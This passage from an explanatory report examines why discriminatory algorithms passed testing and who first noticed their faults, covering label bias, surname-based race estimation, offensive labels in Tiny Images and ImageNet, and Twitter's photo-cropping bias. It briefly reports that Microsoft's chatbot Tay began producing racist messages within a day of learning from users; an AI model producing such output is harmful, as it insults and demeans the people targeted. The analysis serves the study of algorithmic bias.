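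The two sides disagree most about whether choosing a model partly for its effect on racial groups amounts to treating people by race. *Ricci* allows the argument that it does not, because the Court let employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. A developer comparing models before release is in a similar position. The objection is also stronger against some remedies than others. Earnest stopped judging borrowers by their college's default rate, which did not require knowing anyone's race. Amsterdam's developers weighted past cases differently by nationality, and an American court might well regard the same correction by race as disparate treatment.

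## Why the faults passed testing and daily use

A developer can choose the less harmful of two models only if some test shows the difference between them. Many of the systems described so far had passed a test, and several then stayed in use for years. Their developers had usually tested how well the model matched its data, and a discriminatory model can match its data very well.

### Tests that repeat the data's faults

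Developers normally hold back part of their data, perhaps a fifth, train the model on the rest, and then count how often it correctly predicts the labels in the held-back part. This test can reveal that a model has memorised its examples, but it cannot catch a fault that runs through the whole dataset, because the test cases share it.

Suppose an employer has records of 2,000 past trainees, 1,000 from each of two groups, and 600 people in each group did good work (the figures are invented). Managers recorded all 600 good workers in the first group as good, but only 400 of the 600 in the second. A model that reproduces these records exactly scores 100% when tested against them, although it is wrong about 200 people in the second group. A model that correctly identified all 1,200 good workers would score 90%, and the developer would discard it. Ten times as many records from the same managers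 would give the same two scores. Only a separate measure of good work could expose the error, as blood tests did for the hospital software that predicted costs.

Even when the labels are correct, an average can hide poor results for a group that makes up little of the test set, as happened with the face programs. Results on old cases may also not hold for new ones. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked balanced until the city tried it on live applications.

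Chien and colleagues, who examined 15 American legal actions over algorithmic discrimination, describe another gap in testing, which occurs when one company's system uses another company's score. A tenant-screening company can test its own formula thoroughly without checking how a credit bureau calculated the scores that go into it. If past discrimination has lowered some people's credit scores, landlords, insurers and employers who use those scores can pass on the disadvantage.

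### No column to compare

A company can't compare its results by race unless it knows each person's race, and often it doesn't. Legislators have restricted the collection of race data partly to prevent misuse, since a lender who never learns an applicant's race can't openly use it against her. Other companies don't ask. In 2007 the insurer Allstate settled a lawsuit claiming that its pricing overcharged minority customers. According to Chien and colleagues, Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people the settlement was meant to cover.

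American mortgages are an exception, because federal law makes lenders report data on their loans, including applicants' race. In 2022 the credit union regulator used these public records to study racial gaps in lending. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union the following year cited that research.

Investigators without such records often estimate race from surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures:

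P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that an area is home to 2% of the country's Black residents and 0.5% of its white residents (these figures are also invented). Someone with that surname who lives there is four times as likely to be Black as white, so the method gives an 80% probability that she is Black.

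Random errors in such guesses about race make a gap look smaller, as in the earlier example of an advert's audience. When the errors are not random, the gap can look bigger. Suppose a bank approves 30% of applicants in the south of a city and 60% in the north, whatever their race. An investigator who knows only the addresses counts everyone in the south as Black and everyone in the north as white. The investigator would find a racial gap of 30 percentage points, which is bigger than the real gap if either area has both Black and white applicants.

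| | Applicants in the south | Applicants in the north | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 | 50 | 40% |
| White applicants | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Counted as Black | 150 | 0 | 30% |
| Counted as white | 0 | 150 | 60% |

The real gap is ten percentage points, but the investigator finds 30. A company could fairly object to the 30-point figure, even though it does approve fewer Black applicants.

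### What one person can see

Even someone who knows everyone's race needs a lot of decisions to detect a gap. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Statisticians commonly want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap, and that detects a real gap 80% of the time. The number of decisions they need from each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

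Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Reliably detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 40% takes about 390 decisions per group (the formula gives 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388). For rates of 50% and 45%, it takes about 1,560.

An applicant sees only one decision, and comparing results with friends does little to reveal discrimination. If ten Black and ten white applicants compared their results, the Black applicants would have at least as many approvals as the white applicants 41% of the time.

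A loan officer sees more decisions, but still too few to find the gap quickly. If one applicant in ten is Black, the test needs about 2,100 applications, 210 of them from Black applicants. An officer who handles ten applications a week would need four years to see that many, and would have to keep a count by race. A large bank might make that many decisions in a few days, so people with access to all its records could find the gap quickly if they looked.

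Doctors have much the same problem as the loan officer. At the hospital that used the cost score, Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had on average one more chronic condition than white patients with the same score. Suppose the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 3, and a doctor sees 16 white and 4 Black patients with scores near the threshold each year (these figures are invented). She would need 22 years to detect the difference with the same reliability. She would also have to notice patients whose scores were too low for the software to suggest them.

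Doctors used a faulty warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without recognising how badly it performed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted the system, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez suggests that doctors didn't notice because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. The check did not concern race, but a fault that affects only some patients would be even harder to notice.

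People may also trust a program over their own judgement. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and less experienced ones did worse. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

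Formal approval does not necessarily catch these faults. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) argues that hospitals completed risk assessments and ethics approvals for systems that their staff did not understand well enough to evaluate. She adds that hospitals seldom require staff to be able to check for differences between groups, or test whether they can. She presents her argument as a hypothesis, based on three well-known failures that include the sepsis model and the cost score.

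### 80 Million Tiny Images

Some faults can be found without statistics, just by reading the labels. In the 2008 paper *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many pictures a program needs before it can recognise a new one just by finding similar ones. They took 75,062 nouns from WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words. Over eight months, their software entered each noun into seven search engines and downloaded the results. After removing duplicates and blank images, they had 79,302,017 pictures, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They labelled each picture with the noun used to find it.

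WordNet includes slurs, which is reasonable for a record of how people use English, but labeling a photograph with a slur insults the person in it.

Torralba and colleagues labelled 3,526 pictures by hand and found that, beyond the first hundred search results, only about 44% matched the search word. They considered it impractical to clean such a large collection, and showed that a program could still recognise objects reasonably well. They checked whether the pictures matched the words, but not whether the words were acceptable. They were also unlikely to come across a particular slur by chance. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with one racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. That is about one in 40,000, so a random sample of 3,526 pictures would include one of them less than 9% of the time.

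Reading the whole list of words at one a second would have taken 21 hours, while viewing the collection of pictures at that rate would have taken two and a half years without a break.

Twelve years later, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reported that the labels included slurs for ethnic groups and that nobody had ever audited the collection. The labels were public, since anyone could browse a version with 2.2 million pictures on MIT's website. The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* reported that thousands of images had racist labels for Black and Asian people or derogatory labels for women. The creators withdrew the collection within days of hearing from the news site and asked researchers to delete their copies. Torralba said the laboratory had not known about the labels. "It is clear that we should have manually screened them," he told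 The Register.

The creators explained in their public letter that the pictures were too many and too small for people to be sure of removing every offensive one by hand. This was a good reason to withdraw the collection, because an obscene picture can have a harmless label, but it does not explain why nobody had read the list of words used as labels. The Register warned that products trained on the collection might repeat the slurs, but did not name one that had.

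### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures that helped start the modern boom in image recognition, also took its categories from WordNet. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that ImageNet's creators tried to remove insults in 2009 by deleting every category that WordNet described as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". Insults without such a description stayed in. Crowd workers then received a word, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched, so they, like the checkers of Tiny Images, checked the pictures but not the words.

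In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found photographs of a child in sunglasses in a category for failures and losers, and of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a sleeping woman is a snob, so workers who agreed on such a label shared a guess or a stereotype.

The team behind *Towards Fairer Datasets*, which included some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed all its categories of people.

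| Result of the review | Categories |
|---|---|
| Potentially offensive | 1,593 |
| Not offensive, but hard to judge from a picture | 1,081 |
| Suitable for training | 158 |
| Total | 2,832 |

The 1,593 categories contained 600,040 pictures. The 12 graduate students who did the first review flagged both slurs and words that could offend if misapplied, such as those for religions and sexual orientations.

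The field's best-known test did not cover most of these categories. Results reported "on ImageNet" usually came from an annual contest that used 1,000 categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. ImageNet's creators had looked for slurs but had relied on WordNet to identify them. Paglen's view, reported by Wired (2019), that the people who built such collections seemed to have no idea what was in them is therefore a little unfair to ImageNet's creators.

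### How reuse made unread data look reliable

Researchers have good reason to reuse data, because they can show that a new algorithm beats an old one only by running both on the same examples. A widely used dataset therefore becomes the obvious choice for the next paper. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers on educational data and found that 116 of their 172 datasets came from earlier publications. A few of these datasets appeared very often. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found the same concentration in research on software that recommends products and films.

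A paper that reports an accuracy score tests the algorithm and assumes that the labels are right, yet each new paper makes the dataset look better established. In 2020, according to The Register, researchers were still using Tiny Images to compare algorithms, although *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that the accuracy of many of its labels was unclear. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) had already mentioned, without comment, that the labels came from WordNet.

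Even plain errors can go unnoticed in a heavily used dataset. The Iris dataset, a small table of flower measurements, is one of the most popular teaching examples in machine learning. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that people used it for years before anyone discovered that several versions with different measurements were circulating.

Reusing a dataset or model does not always spread its bad labels. The popular dataset CIFAR-10 takes its pictures from Tiny Images, but its makers labelled them independently. Developers who adapt a model to a new task usually replace its list of labels, so a slur in the old list need not appear in the new product.

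Developers can be slow to adopt corrected data. In 2021, ImageNet's team published a cleaned version that kept only 158 of its categories of people. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) surveyed 65 models trained on the full collection and available in a popular online library. Only one used the cleaned version, although developers had trained 20 of the models since its release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offered, and most of the rest used versions that companies had made for themselves. The cleaned version also still contained 25,593 pictures from deleted categories under other labels. Luccioni and Crawford could not tell how many commercial products had used any of these versions.

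Withdrawn collections also stay in use. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites research that found published papers had used Tiny Images and two other withdrawn collections, both of pictures of people, hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal. Copies remained on file-sharing sites and inside newer collections. The *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) notes that derived collections can lose the original's warnings.

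Text collections have a similar problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 145 retracted scientific papers in a training collection. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The study covers scientific errors rather than discrimination, but a developer who trusts the collection would miss warnings about either.

### Neglected checks and closed files

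Checking data has long earned researchers less credit than improving algorithms. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) recalls that in 1992 the editor of the journal *Machine Learning* complained that researchers used the standard datasets to calculate accuracy without regard to any larger task. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 people who built AI systems in India, Africa and the United States, for uses such as health and lending. Of these, 92% had at least once experienced an early data problem that caused harm later in the project. The interviewees described data work as undervalued, and the problems often stayed hidden until the system was in use. The 92% figure covers data problems of every kind, not only those that led to discrimination.

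Legal duties to audit have had limited effect so far. For a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, published by Lucas Wright and colleagues in 2024, students searched the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits for 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and outsiders cannot tell which employers are exempt and which ignored it. A review cited by Sánchez found that researchers mostly test decision software for high-risk pregnancies on past records and seldom measure its effect on patients. An independent check revealed the sepsis model's poor results, but a hospital has to allow such a check and someone has to pay for it.

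Secrecy keeps many outsiders from checking these systems for bias. Northpointe never published the COMPAS formula, and Workday kept its bias tests confidential as legal advice. Chien and colleagues write that companies often give investigators incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because of poor records and sometimes on purpose. Mandatory reporting, as with mortgages, partly reduces this secrecy, but some people never learn that an algorithm was used to judge them and so have no reason to complain.

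Secrecy also affects which datasets get a bad reputation. Critics could read the labels in Tiny Images and ImageNet because the creators had put both datasets online. Prabhu and Birhane could not examine Google's JFT-300M, which reportedly has more than 300 million pictures in about 18,000 categories and has been used in well-known research. They wrote that Google had not even said officially what "JFT" stood for.

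## Who noticed first: technologists, customers or the people affected

The table lists twelve well-documented cases. The last column shows the time from when the system came into use until the public or a regulator learned of the fault.

| System | First person known to have noticed | Occupation | How they noticed | Years in use before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St George's admissions program | William Evans, 1984 | Junior administrator | Worked with the program | 4 |
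| Dutch childcare benefits checks | Parents and their lawyers | Various | The tax authority reclaimed benefits | About 6 |
| Adverts that mention an arrest | Latanya Sweeney | Professor of government and technology | Searched for her own name | Unknown |
| Amazon's résumé ratings | Amazon's own team, 2015 | Machine-learning specialists | Not public | Experimental; public learned 4 years after work began |
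| Google Photos | Jacky Alciné, 2015 | Software engineer | Looked through his own photos | About 1 month |
| COMPAS | ProPublica's reporters, 2016 | Journalists | Compared scores with later arrests | At least 3 |
| Word vectors | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016 | Computer scientists | Tested analogies | Unknown |
| Face programs | Joy Buolamwini, 2016 | Graduate student in computing | A program did not detect her face | Unknown |
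| Health-cost score | Obermeyer and colleagues | Health and machine-learning researchers | Ran routine checks on hospital data | At least 4 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Prabhu and Birhane, 2020 | AI researchers | Examined the labels | 12 |
| Twitter's photo cropping | Colin Madland, 2020 | Researcher | The preview cut out his Black colleague | About 2 |
| SafeRent's tenant score (alleged fault) | Mary Louis, 2021 | Prospective tenant | Rejected despite good references | Unknown |

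Technologists, meaning people who build or study software for a living, noticed the problem first in seven of the twelve cases. Amazon's was the only case in which they had developed the system themselves. Three of the other six, Alciné, Sweeney and Buolamwini, found the fault by accident, when a product they were using failed to work for them or produced output that insulted them personally.

The result is different when the cases are sorted by role instead of profession. The first person to notice was using the product in four cases, including Madland's, and had been harmed by the fault in five. An operator's ordinary staff noticed first only once, at St George's.

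The claim that technologists noticed before users is therefore mostly right if "users" means operators, such as hospitals and courts. It is wrong if "users" means customers, because several of the technologists were customers themselves. The companies that built the systems also deserve less credit than the claim implies, because outsiders found nearly all the faults. These are famous cases, not a random sample, and a few are hard to classify. Counting Madland as a technologist, for example, would raise the technologists' total from seven to eight.

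The Dutch parents knew that the tax authority was treating them as fraudsters, but they could not tell from a demand for repayment that a model had helped choose whom to check. In 2020, after the scandal had broken, the data protection authority published its report on the use of nationality.

### What technologists could do

Robyn Speer first saw the problem with word vectors while analysing restaurant reviews. In ConceptNet's tutorial, Speer recalls that all the Mexican restaurants were getting lower scores "for no good reason". The owner of one Mexican restaurant would have seen only a disappointing score, but Speer could compare many restaurants, then change "Italian" to "Mexican" in the same sentence and see the score fall.

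Speer also knew what to look for, because Caliskan and colleagues had published their test of Black and white names three months before the tutorial appeared, and Speer could use their lists of names. Someone who knows about a fault in one system can check for it in the next, but a customer who gets one strange result may take it for a random mistake.

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported that Obermeyer's team found the bias in the health-cost score by accident, while studying whether care programmes worked. The researchers could detect it because they had both the scores and the patients' health records, which outside researchers seldom get. Optum, which made the software, could have run the same comparison at any time, but did so only after the team contacted it.

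### Why operators were slow

Like the loan officer and the doctor, operators make too few comparisons to spot most gaps, and they also tend to trust the score. At St George's, Joe Collier saw a handwritten number on the form of each applicant he interviewed and guessed that it had decided who got an interview. Collier writes that he sent the dean four letters asking how the school selected students and received one reply, which did not answer his question. The dean told him in a corridor that Collier would not understand the computer program.

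An operator also has little reason to look for people the system has wrongly left out. A hospital is unlikely to get a complaint from a patient who does not know that a care programme exists. The software may save the operator work, as it did at St George's, while its mistakes harm other people.

Developers and operators can each assume that the other will catch a fault. Nature reported that Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. But doctors at the hospital the researchers studied had corrected little of the bias.

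Operators can notice, as William Evans, the administrator at St George's, did. He processed applications with the program, which displayed questions about sex and ethnicity and produced a score as soon as someone answered them. He could therefore run the same kind of test as Speer, changing one answer and watching the score. Few operators of newer systems can do this, because the software does not let them change an applicant's details and may not show which details it uses.

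### Auditing by ordinary users

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues argue that users often find harmful behaviour that planned audits miss. They call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when people notice a problem while using a product, tell others, and test their explanations. Some of these efforts end with the company changing the product.

A planned audit can only test for what its designers think of. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months reducing racial and gender bias in image-captioning software, then learned after release that it was calling mosques and synagogues "churches". *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that auditors may miss such failures because they lack the cultural knowledge or experience to recognise a harm, or because some harms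 appear only when people use a system in ways the auditors did not expect. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, began producing racist messages less than 24 hours after people started using it.

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases, and in nine of them they identify one or two people who started the investigation. These nine cases support the idea that users notice first, but the people who noticed were not typical users. All of them were researchers, programmers, engineers or technology entrepreneurs. One was Safiya Noble, a professor of information studies who got pornography when she searched Google for "black girls" while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and nieces. Another was a computer engineer who noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to certain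 countries, such as Lebanon.

Groups of users without particular technical training were the first to notice the other six cases. Some Google Maps users, for example, found that searching for a racial slur led to the White House while Barack Obama was president.

Users can also be wrong, or unable to prove that they are right. David Heinemeier Hansson's complaint about the Apple Card is among the 15 cases, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared their experiences on Yelp's forums for years and sued the company, but never proved the accusation. Users of the travel site Booking.com were right about a simpler complaint, that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. The company later lowered the minimum to 1.

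### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018, Twitter began using a program to crop photos for previews. The program had learned from recordings of eye movements to predict where people would look first in a picture. It scored each point in a photo and cropped around the highest-scoring one. Nothing about the eye-movement data suggested a racial preference.

Before launch, Twitter tested the program on pictures that combined two faces, such as a white person's and a Black person's. It ran 200 trials for each pair of groups and recorded which face scored higher. The tests showed no racial or gender bias, according to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020).

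In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white researcher, was trying to help a Black colleague whose head kept disappearing on Zoom. Madland posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side on Twitter, and the preview showed only him. He swapped the two halves and posted it again, with the same result.

Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many posted their own tests. One user put a photo of Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at one end of a long picture and a photo of Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that tie color might explain the result, since McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue. The user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others changed the background or contrast, or tested cartoon characters and dogs.

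These tests were ingenious, but a collection of tweets cannot show whether the program preferred white faces. Even an unbiased program would choose the white person in about half of such pictures, and people are more likely to share those. One user pointed out at the time that single examples proved little, and another ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs, in which the program chose Black faces more often.

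Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used photographs of celebrities whose sex and ethnicity were listed in Wikidata, a public database, and divided the people into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of these groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of photographs, joined each pair side by side, and recorded which person the program chose.

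The table combines their results with the rounded figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The ratio is the less favoured group's share divided by the other group's.

| Comparison, with the favoured group first | Favoured group chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57% | 0.75 |
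| White and Black men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The users were right that the program favored white faces, but the bias was weaker than their examples suggested. It was also smaller than the bias toward women, which had attracted much less attention. If the program had the same four-point bias toward white faces when Twitter first tested it, a 200-trial test would have detected it only about one time in five.

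The margin of error of about one percentage point accounts only for the random choice of pairs. The photographs included just 213 white women, so other photographs could give somewhat different results.

The cause may have been contrast, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The user's 92 trials had a white background, which would explain why the algorithm favoured Black faces in them. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and add that a technical cause would not excuse the result.

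Always choosing the highest score made small differences matter more. For example, if two faces in a group photo score 0.51 and 0.49, the preview will show the first face every time, although the program rated the two almost equally. Yee and colleagues suggest choosing at random in proportion to the scores, or letting the person who posts the photo decide.

Yee and colleagues also examined a complaint that the program cropped photos to women's bodies. For each sex, at most three of 100 photographs were cropped around something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt. This does not support the complaint, though the sample was small and they call the analysis preliminary.

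Yee and colleagues recommended dropping the program. Equal percentages would not help someone the preview had cut out of her own photo, and there is no correct answer to which of two people matters more. By May 2021 Twitter's phone apps showed photos of standard proportions in full, and users could see the preview before posting. Twitter concluded that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop a picture.

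### Complaints that nobody heard

Twitter had received a warning 20 months before Madland's post. In January 2019 a researcher noticed that the preview of a news article's picture showed two men's heads but cut off two women's. Only a handful of people responded, and nothing changed. Prominence doesn't seem to explain why Madland's post drew more attention, since Shen and colleagues found that he and the researcher had similar numbers of followers. Black Lives Matter may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, but Shen and colleagues leave the question open.

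That complaint survives because researchers went looking for it. Others have probably been lost, which could distort any list of who noticed first. Suppose affected people without technical training notice 80 faults first and technologists notice 20 first. If the press reports half of the technologists' complaints but only one in twenty of the others, the public record will contain ten faults found by technologists and four found by affected people. Technologists would appear to have come first 71% of the time, when the true figure was 20%.

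These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But Alciné could explain to other programmers what he had found, Sweeney could publish a study, and Hansson had a large audience. Shen and colleagues also began with high-profile cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more, so their 15 cases probably over-represent people who were good at getting attention.

Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of them and identified 9,001 incidents since 2016. They warn that the databases, which rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They classified each incident by the kind of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which organisation was responsible, but not by who discovered it.

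Researchers could examine company filings with the US securities regulator from before and after 1,901 incidents. Companies had reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%, in the filings. They may have noticed many more, since the figure covers only what they told investors. Still, it suggests that the public record would contain few incidents if it depended on companies to report them.

### Knowing about a fault and acting on it

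Some people noticed a fault years before anyone stopped it. When Evans raised his concerns at St George's in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. According to Collier, the reason given in an internal memo was that Collier might hear of it and had a "known interest in racial questions". St George's continued to screen applicants with the program for another two years.

In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past the open door of the office where Evans was using the program. Geoffrey Franglen, who had written it, came in while they were looking at the scores. Collier told him that it was illegal and had to stop, and Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." If Collier's account is right, Evans had reported the bias inside the school, so the Commission for Racial Equality's criticism of staff who kept quiet did not apply to everyone.

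Amazon's specialists discovered the problem about three years before Dastin reported it to the public. Amazon had already abandoned the project when his report appeared, but other employers building similar tools could not learn from its mistake in the meantime. One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon kept a reduced version for simple tasks, such as removing duplicate candidate profiles.

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, said that criminal risk scores might make existing disparities in the courts worse. He asked the Sentencing Commission, the federal body that sets sentencing guidelines, to study them. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the commission did not launch a study, so the newsroom did its own. That study, published two years after Holder's warning, was the first to test his suspicion with data on thousands of defendants.

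The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, later requested the commission's study and sued the Justice Department to get it. The department admitted the study did not exist, according to EPIC (2017). The lawsuit also produced emails confirming that the department had written a report on predictive policing in 2014, two years before Lum and Isaac published their simulation of Oakland.

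People who speak up can also suffer for it. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality the day after Collier saw the scores, and gave the dean a copy. Collier writes that most of his colleagues then ostracised him and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. Burke, who was Black, had predicted that the school would treat Collier as a traitor to its "white tribe". Collier became a professor several years later and eventually received a public apology.
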